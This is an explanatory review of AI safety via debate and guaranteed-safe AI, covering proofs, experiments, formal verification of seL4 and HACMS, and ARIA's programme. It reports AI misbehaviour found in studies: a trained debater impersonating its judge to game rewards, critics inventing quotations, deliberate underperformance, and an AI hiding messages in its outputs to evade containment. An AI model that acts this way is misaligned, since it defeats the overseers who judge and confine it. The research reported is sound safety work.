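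The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him uses the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it, and real training would have to find him some other way. The limit on Bob's computation also grows by a factor of eight for each extra subclaim in a round, which amounts to a factor of 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The error came from the preprint's definition of stability. The acknowledgements thank the proof checker Lean for not accepting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions.

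*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives simpler rules for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses at once, or pick a part to examine. If Alice falsely claims that 60 of the 90 drug studies are positive when most aren't, at least 15 of the 60 must be false, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by picking at random. Over 16 independent tries, he has a 99% chance of catching her at least once. If she claims that 50 of 99 studies are positive, a single error would overturn her majority, and Bob wins by pointing that out.

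These rules work for each question, not just on average. They make honesty a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other debate rules that use human judgement only by asking for verdicts can do substantially better on these problems. The number of debates needed to catch a lie rises roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With ρ at 4, three levels need 64 debates, compared with 729,000 separate checks if Alice splits every claim into 90 and people examine everything. Ten levels need over a million debates. Cleverer rules of the same kind therefore can't make a long, fragile argument much easier to check, even if it is true.

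In August 2026 Irving told 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast about AI risk, that "we don't have a good solution" to obfuscated arguments. The result from October does little to change this, because the new rules exclude not only the arguments in which dishonest debaters can hide lies but also honest arguments with the same structure.

### Tests with AI debaters

Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single debater argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on people's approval. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a test in which half of New York University's debate team argued about a story that the judges couldn't read, though the debaters could show them verified quotations. Michael and others reported in 2023 that judges did better with debate than with consultancy in a test of this kind. *Human-LLM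 Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors under consultancy to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. GPT-4 was a less useful debater than the human debaters.

Khan and others found in 2024 that AI debaters could help too, again when the judges couldn't see the text. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes experiments in which consultancy had the opposite result. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result. This contrast is some of the best early evidence for debate, because it suggests that persuasive skill can help the judge when there is an opponent.

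But a debater with exclusive access to a text can help a judge just by quoting it. A later study from 2024, led by Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind, gave judges the same information as the debaters on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. The gains over consultancy were smaller, and judges who read debates were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered directly.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines why debate helps in some such settings and not in others. One AI solved a problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles. The table shows the change from consultancy on a 100-point score that weights the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions equally.

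| Task | Debater | Judge | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The first result fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the two smallest changes could easily be chance. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but a developer could test for both conditions with little effort before relying on debate.

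The judges improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. So a second opinion helped these judges more than the back-and-forth argument did.

### Judges with the same blind spot

Errors that judges share matter much more than random ones. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time and they err independently, a majority vote of 11 judges is wrong about 1% of the time. If all 11 have the same mistaken intuition about a question, the vote is no better than a single judge's decision, and a debater can learn to steer towards such questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems that their rules don't solve.

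In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate could correct beliefs people already held. They chose little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements in three short turns each. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that may be due to chance.

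This is evidence that debate can lead people away from a false belief, but random guessing would have scored 50%. These judges fell far short of the 90% that Barnes wanted, although they were members of the public who each read one brief debate. Trained judges with more time might do much better.

Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. An earlier comparison, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), used AI judges on claims about Covid and the climate. A consultant who was right helped them more than a debate did, but one who was wrong made them much less accurate, so debate was safer when nobody knew whether the consultant was right.

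Voudouris and others argued on theoretical grounds in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that varied juries might reduce the danger. In Carro's experiments, weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of human judges from 45.8% to 65.3%. No form of group decision clearly helped the AI judges. When similar judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one, but the opposite happened in more varied groups.

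A debater can also exploit the way people read. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI systems argue about who was guilty in four detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim that might anchor the reader's opinion. Among 369 judges, these changes moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The plausible range was 2.9 to 14.2 points, and the experiment was too small to show which of the four changes worked.

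The design probably made manipulation look more effective than it would be in a live debate. Liu and colleagues kept only speeches that had swayed at least one AI judge in a trial run. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't object to the jargon or point out the fallacy. A trained opponent would have a strong reason to do both, though this would help only if the judge took the objections into account.

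### Debaters that learn

None of these experiments trained an AI by rewarding it for winning, which is how debate is supposed to make a system honest. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way at Google DeepMind, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, but in debate training they used the answers only to measure the results. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train.

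| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alice alone, with the weaker AI as judge | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob, with the same judge | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, with rewards for matching the known answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the answer key, but its effect after accuracy peaked matters more. When Alice trained alone, her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she was learning to fool the judge. She began to write comments posing as the judge, which appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's own responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob present, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability could be very valuable on real tasks without an answer key, where developers wouldn't know when to stop training.

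In early trials, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit solved this, but it also stopped him from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debaters will usually learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. Bob was also instructed to confirm correct solutions, but he eventually learned to attack them anyway because he gained only when Alice lost.

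When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge, but she too began using capital letters and making accusations. Training had made Alice's answers more accurate but did not make either debater argue fairly. For a safety case that defines honesty as correctness, the gain in accuracy may be enough on mathematics problems, but it is less reassuring on questions where the judge cannot reliably tell a bluff from a good point.

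Two other studies from 2026, which Kenton and colleagues summarise, were less encouraging. Wells and others also trained debaters on mathematics, but used easier problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with false objections. Gould, Pfau and others imitated training by generating several speeches and keeping the best. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic raised it little further.

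### Training that settles in the wrong place

Kenton and colleagues matched Alice and Bob against earlier and later versions of each other to see whether training was approaching an equilibrium. Bob seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training, and Alice about 40% of the way through. They didn't cycle through strategies that each defeated the last, which had been a real possibility.

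However, they had not reached the best possible play. Alice's accuracy levelled off below what she achieved with the answer key. Bob learned to label solutions right or wrong well when the researchers trained him with known answers, so debate had left some of his ability unused. Learning to convince the judge of the truth was much slower, which meant an honest debater could identify the right answer and still get little reward. The judge may have been hard to persuade or inconsistent.

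A model can also miss a better strategy by chance. If a debater has a one-in-a-million chance of trying a particular winning argument in each debate, there is less than a 10% chance that the argument will appear in 100,000 debates. A debater could deliberately lower that chance to zero through exploration hacking.

Kenton and colleagues began testing this by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy climbed to about its usual peak. They call this a relatively mild test. Alice presumably still got some answers right at first, which gave training something to reward, and she sometimes wrote that she was supposed to be wrong. A model strongly disposed to hide an ability might do neither.

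The guarantee for prover-estimator debate also depends on the type of equilibrium, because it assumes that Alice settles on a strategy and Bob then finds the best reply. In practice both usually learn at once, so Bob may be adapting to a strategy that Alice has already changed. Under the rules from October 2026, Bob's best strategy doesn't depend on Alice's, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable. But the debaters would still have to discover the honest strategy before training could reinforce it.

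Irving uses Go to illustrate the danger. A program that trains against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a stronger one. The same thing seems to happen in debate. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. Bob can keep improving, but the judge is also a kind of fixed opponent, because people can't improve as fast as an AI in training.

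Irving describes three ways training could turn out for systems that exceed human ability. Training might start close enough to good behaviour that each stage moves the system closer to it. It might start too far away, so that small cheats grow into larger ones. Or the training method might have no good equilibrium, in which case more training only makes things worse. Irving hopes for a method with a good equilibrium that developers can reach by starting in the right place, but doesn't think anyone can yet say whether current methods qualify.

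### From today's models to superhuman ones

People can argue for hours and answer each other hundreds of times. Irving said in August 2026 that AI models can manage only a couple of turns of this kind of argument before their accuracy declines and the exchange breaks down. A superhuman system wouldn't have that weakness, so Irving is sure that current experiments don't yet test the situation that matters.

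Rebuttals added nothing in the study by Elasky and colleagues, and in Google DeepMind's experiments an extra round helped only when the judge was unusually weak. The successes so far have therefore come mostly from a single, well-aimed criticism. They hardly test the central idea of debate, in which two sides work down through a huge argument to one small point, or the problem of obfuscated arguments, which a liar needs room to build. Only Barnes's experiments gave debaters that room, and the liars in them found a strategy that nobody could stop.

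The gap between judge and debater is also small in these studies. Google DeepMind's judge could solve about 66% of the mathematics problems alone, the debater could solve about 75% after training, and the two models were closely related. People who supervise a superhuman system would be much further behind. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the gap grew. Earlier research found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. If their criticism improves faster than their answers become harder to criticise, debate could still work far beyond human ability. Developers may be able to limit the gap by using each generation of models to judge the next, but errors in one generation's judgement could carry over into its successor.

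Bad results probably carry over to stronger systems more reliably than good ones. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, well behind the best systems of late 2026, could already impersonate its judge and invent quotations. More capable debaters should be able to find subtler tricks. Better judges will catch some of these, but a judge that catches every trick today's debaters try may still miss those that only a stronger system could devise.

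Irving proposes combining mathematical models of superhuman debaters with small experiments that each recreate one expected obstacle. To study obfuscated arguments, researchers could train debaters on questions with known answers, let them build arguments hundreds of steps long, and count how often a dishonest debater wins with an argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Researchers can't run this experiment until models can sustain an argument for more than a few turns.

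## Whether the world and its dangers can be written as mathematics

Unlike the judge of a debate, a proof checker cannot be swayed by jargon or false confidence, but it can only check statements written as mathematics. Guaranteed-safe AI therefore depends on how much of the world, and of what people mean by danger, can be written this way.

### A network and a research report

Suppose a power company wants to keep packets of data from an untrusted network away from the controller of a generator. Its engineers can write the requirement like this:

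For every packet p and every route r, if p enters from the untrusted network, then r does not deliver p to the controller.

The network's software handles packets, routes and deliveries directly, so these words have exact meanings. A network also has a limited number of links and forwarding rules, so it is possible to prove that no route breaks the requirement.

Even so, the engineers could easily write the wrong requirement. A program at the edge of the network might read a malicious command in an outside packet and copy it into a new packet. The attacker's command would then reach the controller even though no outside packet did. The engineers could instead require that nothing outsiders send affects what the controller receives, but that may be too strict, because the generator may have to respond to customers' demand for power. Neither version covers a technician who plugs in an infected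 USB stick. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, point out that people connect many supposedly isolated computers from time to time, often with USB sticks, to update their software.

Suppose an AI has written a research report for the company, and the report must not mislead its readers. The report could mislead them even if every sentence were true, because the AI could describe the one trial that succeeded and leave out nine that failed. If the report has to include all the relevant evidence, someone must define relevance, which depends on what the readers want to decide. If readers have to end up with more accurate beliefs, the engineers must model the readers' minds and already know the truth about the subject, so the company would have little need for the report.

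Engineers can still formalise parts of the requirement. A program can check that each figure in the report matches the data and that each quotation appears in its source. These checks would catch some dishonest reports, but a carefully misleading one could pass them all.

### From intentions to specifications

A person who asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list might want 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 to become either 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. Engineers can specify either result exactly, but only the person who asked knows which is right. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, sees this dependence on the user as the main obstacle to using AI to turn people's wishes into specifications.

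Experts can also miss a gap in a specification. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the answer to appear in both lists and ruled out repeats. Expert reviewers rated it as strong, but an empty answer always satisfies it, so a program that never found anything could have been proved to meet it.

An automatic test found the gap by taking an example with a known answer, altering the answer to make wrong ones, and counting how many of these the specification rejected. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right answer is [2, 3]. The flawed specification accepts this answer and rejects the wrong answers [2, 3, 5] and [2, 2, 3]. But it also accepts [2] and the empty list, so it catches only two of the four errors. Across the full set of specifications, such tests found three that reviewers had labelled wrongly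 and two with copy-and-paste errors.

AI can also help users work out what they want. TiCoder looks for cases where its candidate programs disagree, then asks the user whether a particular output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, using TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. Another system, 3DGen, turned the written standards for 20 network data formats into formal specifications, from which other software generated provably correct code.

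Most of this evidence comes from small, self-contained programs, where users can recognise the right output when they see it. Lahiri considers it an open question what such a specification would mean for a machine-learning system. The methods also rely on human judgement, as debate does, but people can take their time over a specification because a checker can apply a correct one to any number of outputs.

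### When the world model is wrong

Even a correct specification protects people only if the world model is accurate enough. Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to 0.001 if the model is right, and engineers think there is a 0.05 chance that the model is wrong. The proof gives no protection in that case, so the cautious assumption is that harm is then certain. The overall limit is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.051.

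The upper bound on the risk has risen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. The table shows what would reduce it.

| Limit on harm if the model is right | Chance that the model is wrong | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.051 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

Making the proof perfect would barely reduce the risk, whereas making the model ten times as reliable would remove almost nine-tenths of it. No proof can supply the 0.05 chance that the model is wrong. Engineers have to estimate it, for instance from how often similar models have failed, and they may have little evidence for a new kind of system. Any chance that the specification leaves out an important harm adds to the total risk in the same way.

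The calculation overstates the risk from ordinary faults, since most errors in a model of a power grid wouldn't cause a blackout. It overstates the risk less if an attacker, human or AI, is searching for places where the model and reality differ. A run-time monitor and a backup controller would help. If they prevented harm in 90% of the cases where the model was wrong, the overall limit would again be about 0.006, but the 90% is also an estimate.

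Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software-testing tool with about a million users, makes a related criticism in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) replies that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that with guaranteed-safe AI researchers at least write them down for people to inspect.

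Moving the problem is useful if it becomes easier to solve. Grid engineers can compare a model of an electrical transformer with years of measurements, but nobody can check a large neural network that way. Hatfield-Dodds considers such networks far too large for formal verification, and Ammann largely agrees, so the proofs cover the AI's outputs and surroundings rather than the network itself.

### Models that are true but vague

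In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the most serious dangers from AI are too complicated to model precisely, and that even with a perfect theory, nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. Ammann answers that a model only has to be *sound*, meaning that everything it implies is true. For example, a model might imply only that a machine's temperature stays below 50 degrees. If the machine is safe at any temperature below 50, engineers don't need to know its exact temperature or the exact state in which it started.

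A sound model can still be too vague to use. Suppose engineers know the temperature to within 0.1 degrees, but their calculation doubles the uncertainty at every step. After ten steps the uncertainty is more than 100 degrees. The model is still sound, but engineers can no longer use it to rule out a fire. Methods that track how quantities depend on one another keep the uncertainty smaller, and engineers can also take a new measurement every few steps.

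Critics doubt that this will be enough for systems that matter. In the comments on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound models can be precise enough to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds also thought run-time monitoring would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee, but when the guarantee depends on a model, a monitor can detect that the model has failed. The objection does show that the word "guaranteed" is misleading. One commenter who works on the approach said the name is a misnomer if the method is just one imperfect layer of protection among several.

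A model can be useful without supporting a guarantee, as one of Ammann's examples shows. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This simplification was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but nobody had proved a limit on the error it introduced. ARIA's theory teams are designing modelling languages that could support such limits, but they will also have to be narrow enough to be useful.

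### Verified software under attack

The best evidence for formal proof comes from software, particularly from HACMS. DARPA, the US defence research agency, started HACMS to test whether verified software could protect vehicles from hackers. The programme's researchers worked on several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter. In each round, professional attackers had six weeks and full access to the designs and source code.

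| Round | Extra help for the attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the programme's changes | None | They took over the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer |
| After phase 1 | None | They could not break into the quadcopter by wireless |
| After phase 2 | Full control of one unverified part of the onboard software | They destroyed the camera software but could not disrupt the flight |

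By the end of phase 1, the researchers had proved three main things about the quadcopter's software:

- It is free of the memory errors that many attacks exploit.
- It ignores every message that is malformed or that lacks the right credentials.
- If a valid message arrives, the motor controller eventually acts on it.

None of the three proofs guarantees that the quadcopter will avoid a tree. The third covers only messages that arrive, so an attacker could still jam the radio.

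In phase 2 the researchers added camera software that ran on unverified Linux, as a manufacturer might. They relied on the seL4 kernel, the verified core of the operating system, to keep Linux apart from the flight-critical software. The attackers started inside the system, as an untrusted AI would, so the test is relevant to containing one. In phase 3 the researchers also tested the helicopter against malware loaded by a dishonest maintenance worker and against a camera that came with malware already on it. Neither could make the helicopter leave its permitted area.

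Six weeks of failed attacks by human experts would normally be weak evidence about an AI attacker in 2026. The proofs make that evidence much stronger because they apply however skilled the attacker is. But they apply only if their assumptions are true, and Fisher and colleagues assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Their early tests also excluded attacks that needed physical access.

seL4 itself has only about 10,000 lines of C code, but proving that the code is correct took about 480,000 lines of proof. Its developers spent two person-years designing and writing it and 11 more on the proof. They and others have been extending the proofs ever since, because each type of processor needs its own. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on seL4, reported in August that it had completed the security proofs for a 64-bit Arm architecture by proving that applications can't learn information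 without authorisation.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the main things that users still have to trust, including:

- about 340 lines of low-level code, in the Arm version;
- about 1,200 lines that start the system;
- the hardware, which must behave as the model predicts;
- any device that can write directly to memory, which must not overwrite the kernel.

The proof of confidentiality also leaves out *timing channels*, through which one program can work out another's secrets from how long something takes. Sison (2026) describes work to bring timing into the proofs, but earlier tests had found that some processors lacked the instructions needed to close every such channel, which a proof about the kernel can't fix. seL4's developers accept that even with mathematical proof "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

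Most operating systems offer far less assurance than seL4. In November 2026 OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that AI had found and confirmed 948 flaws in the unverified Linux kernel, each of which could give an attacker with limited access much greater control. The AI also wrote fixes, and the whole run cost $1.2m, or about $1,270 per flaw. This shows how cheaply AI can now find the kind of mistake that a proof could rule out. Comparing Linux with seL4 doesn't measure the benefit of proof, though, because Linux is far larger and does much more.

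### Bugs outside the proof, and some inside

Verified software still has bugs, mostly in places the proofs don't cover. In one well-known study, researchers tested C compilers on randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. After six years of computer time, the researchers had found no case in which CompCert's verified part translated a program wrongly.

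The same pattern appeared in 2026, when AI was doing more of the work. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an AI-assisted search for flaws in a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The post reports that 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified code, but the search found two bugs in code the proofs did not cover, one of them in the software that runs Lean programs.

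Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) found 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that their makers had presented as formally verified. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four can't be blamed on missing proofs. *The Verification Facade* (2026), from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, later put the total at 16 across six projects and listed wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms among the causes. Unsound axioms are especially serious because a proof checker that accepts one false assumption may accept a proof of almost anything.

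The libraries' makers replied in Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* by citing the record of an older verified library, HACL*. Its 245,000 lines of verified source code had several bugs in nine years of use. This is an impressive record for code that many attackers would like to break, although the company reporting it has an interest in the method. The evidence from both sides suggests that proofs remove most errors of the kinds they cover, but that buyers need to know exactly what the proofs leave out.

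The proof checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept an invalid proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and its developers fixed it in the next test release. Running proofs through a second, separately written checker would make such a bug much less likely to let an invalid proof through. The main proof software behind seL4 already allows such a second check.

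A valid proof can establish a weak property. In August 2026 Runtime Verification, a formal methods company, described its work on replacing a piece of Linux's video code. The company proved that, for every possible input, the new code either returns normally, fails in a controlled way or runs forever. This rules out a dangerous class of bugs, and the company stated the property openly. But a user who heard only that the code was "proved safe" might not realise that the proof allows it to run forever.

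For software, the central claim of guaranteed-safe AI is well supported within limits. Engineers can specify properties such as isolation and memory safety, prove them, and expect the verified software to withstand attack. The evidence is strongest for small components that keep larger, unverified systems apart. ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects will test a more ambitious version of this approach, in which AI does most of the proving.

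Hatfield-Dodds welcomes better software security but doesn't consider it an AI safety programme. Other commenters on Ammann's reply disagreed, because secure software could stop someone from stealing a powerful model or help confine a model working against its developers. Both uses are valuable, but neither shows that the AI itself will behave safely when people give it access to the world.

### Physical systems

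Dickson uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to show how much a software proof leaves out. Engineers formally verified part of its landing system, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

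Some physical systems are easier to model than a landing on Mars. Ammann limits the approach to fields that scientists understand well and in which small disturbances don't grow out of control, such as power grids and supply chains. People are predictable enough in these fields if their choices average out. Suppose each of a million households has a 1% chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute. If they choose independently, the number of kettles will almost always be between 9,700 and 10,300. But if half the households are watching the same football match, they may all boil a kettle at half-time, and a model that assumes independence will be badly wrong. Engineers can add football matches to the model once they think of them, but averaging won't help them predict whether a single operator will ignore an alarm.

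The sharpest disagreement is about biology. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed that machines that make DNA should operate only with a proof that the result was safe. Dickson objected that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body, and Hatfield-Dodds thought the proposal needed something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Supporters have given two different replies.

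Ammann suggests asking the simpler question of whether the virus can get into a human cell. Scientists would model how each of the virus's proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of membrane. If no combination lets the virus in, it can't infect anyone. This would be a sound model of the kind described above, though it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann acknowledges that the full plan is beyond current abilities. The plan also covers only one kind of harm, since bacteria can make people ill without entering their cells.

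Omohundro's more practical reply, in the comments, is that a biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the machine would need a proof that it couldn't make anything else. "The sequence is on the list" is as easy to formalise as the rule about packets. But the proof wouldn't show that the listed sequences were safe, because the board would have settled that by ordinary scientific judgement. The list would also have to grow constantly, or researchers couldn't use the machine for anything new.

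Neither reply solves the problem of connecting the proof to a real machine. Dickson asks how buyers could know that their machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods to tie a certificate to a particular system, but accepts that buyers would still have to trust the hardware. Regular inspections would help, as they do for aircraft, but the guarantee would then also depend on the inspectors.

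Hatfield-Dodds and Ben Goldhaber, a supporter of guaranteed-safe AI, have made a bet that tests the dispute. The bet arose in the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), which proposed a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds put up $10,000 against $1,000 and wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has verified such a design and made at least three working copies. If someone has, experts get another year to try to pick the lock.

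A lock is much simpler than a power grid, but specifying that it cannot be picked is still awkward. One commenter asked whether using a custom-built device would count as picking, or having a robot arm take the key from the owner's pocket. The designers also have to decide how worn the parts may be and how hard an attacker may push. Locksmiths have long argued about these questions, but they have not needed to write the answers as mathematics.

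The evidence for physical systems is much thinner than for software. Engineers already use formal methods in aircraft, railways and vehicles, but mostly to prove properties of the controllers and simplified models of their surroundings. A useful limit on physical risk seems achievable where the physics is well understood, measurements are plentiful and a backup can take over. The HACMS flights add little evidence about physical systems, because their proofs were about software. ARIA's programme will probably supply less than ARIA first planned, because it dropped the phase that would have funded physical applications.

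### General-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI can write emails, give medical advice and run a company's accounts. Nobody has a world model that covers all of this, or a specification of harm that would apply to every conversation. Ammann concedes that guaranteed-safe AI isn't a promising way to build a safe chatbot, because natural language is too open-ended. This matters because conversation and written advice are among the main uses of the most capable systems.

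Ammann proposes confining an AI that might be too dangerous to talk to because it could understand and exploit human psychology. One commenter asked how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Ammann's proposal would require neither, provided that the AI never speaks freely to people and only produces outputs that a program can check.

The AI might still hide a message in its choice of output. To prevent this, Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the output is the only correct one. Suppose the task is to find the cheapest schedule for a group of power stations, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. There is only one right answer, so the AI can only give it or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. If 1,024 schedules were acceptable, the AI could convey ten bits each time by choosing among them. Repeating the task a thousand times could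 convey 10,000 bits, enough for about 200 words of English.

Few tasks have a single correct answer. A program or a drug trial can be designed in many acceptable ways, and any rule that picked out one of them would also have to specify most of the work. Developers could accept a small number of hidden bits, as Ammann also suggests, but in a long report even a tight limit would leave plenty of room to hide information. The same commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify, but nobody in the discussion gave a figure.

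Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates of guaranteed-safe AI describe narrow, well-understood systems when they argue that it is feasible, and powerful general AI when they argue that it is necessary, though he acknowledges that different people often make the two arguments. The complaint is fair to Tegmark and Omohundro, who called provable safety the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, but less fair to Ammann, who claims only that the approach deserves serious investment alongside others.

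Ammann hopes that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of needs. An untrusted AI might schedule power stations under one specification and write network software under another, and people would get much of its value without giving it general freedom to act. This is a reasonable plan for tasks whose success and dangers engineers can define. But every new field would need its own world model and specification, and people would have to check both. No one has yet shown what a specification would look like for a research report that must not mislead its readers.

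## Whether there is time, and whether developers will use the results

Both programmes still have hard problems to solve, and their answers will be of little use if they come too late or no developer adopts them. Irving told 80,000 Hours that *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, will most likely arrive within two to three years, which counting from August 2026 means between August 2028 and August 2029. ARIA's programme ends in late 2027. Resolution hopes to reach its full size in mid-2028, so on this forecast it would have all its staff for little more than a year at most.

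The forecast depends mainly on whether AI gets good at fuzzy tasks, such as long-term planning, and not just tasks with checkable answers. Irving expects companies to manage this by ordinary means, noticing what their models do badly for customers and then buying or generating training data for it. His interviewer thought collecting data on something like running a company could take ten years. Irving agreed that it could, and hopes it will, but said models are also getting better at producing training data. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) gave a looser forecast in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan. They were highly uncertain, but found it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030.

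Dalrymple has already had to give up a plan to contain dangerous superintelligence because there was too little time. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview from July 2026, he recalled estimating in 2022 that the research would take 5 to 10 years, when at least one critic expected 30 to 60. The work is roughly on schedule, and he expects some useful tools at the end of 2027, but he now thinks a containment method would already need to be ready.

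### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA has given three reasons for redirecting Safeguarded AI. In November 2025 it concluded that general-purpose models would soon have the abilities it had planned to fund. Dalrymple told ARIA that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He was reacting to a trend across four or five models. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded expectations.

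This reason counts only against paying a special team to develop those abilities. Guaranteed-safe AI needs something that can find proofs, but the checker works the same way whoever built the proof finder. ARIA even hopes to benefit from the companies' work. The companies want hard new tasks for training their models, so ARIA plans to publish its tools openly. Models trained on these tools should become better at using them, but ARIA can't make the companies do this training.

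ARIA, whose programme Ammann now directs, gave another reason when it dropped its plans for physical applications. It had planned to demonstrate a safer alternative to the general-purpose chatbot, assuming that developers might not make high-risk *dual-use* AI openly available. Dual-use AI can do great harm as well as good. By 2026 ARIA considered that assumption about developers false.

This is a serious problem for gatekeepers. If a power company could get the most capable AI only through a gatekeeper, it would have a strong reason to write the specifications. If it can get the same AI through an ordinary chatbot, the gatekeeper is an optional expense, and an attacker won't use one. The problem doesn't affect a proof about the power company's own software, and software with such a proof becomes more valuable as attackers get better tools.

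The assumption may still prove partly right. When it launched in June 2026, Resolution expected some of the most advanced models to stay out of general use long after they were developed. Dalrymple thinks the United States and China could still agree to give only vetted organisations access to the strongest models. A gatekeeper could be a condition of that access, though ARIA no longer bases its plans on this.

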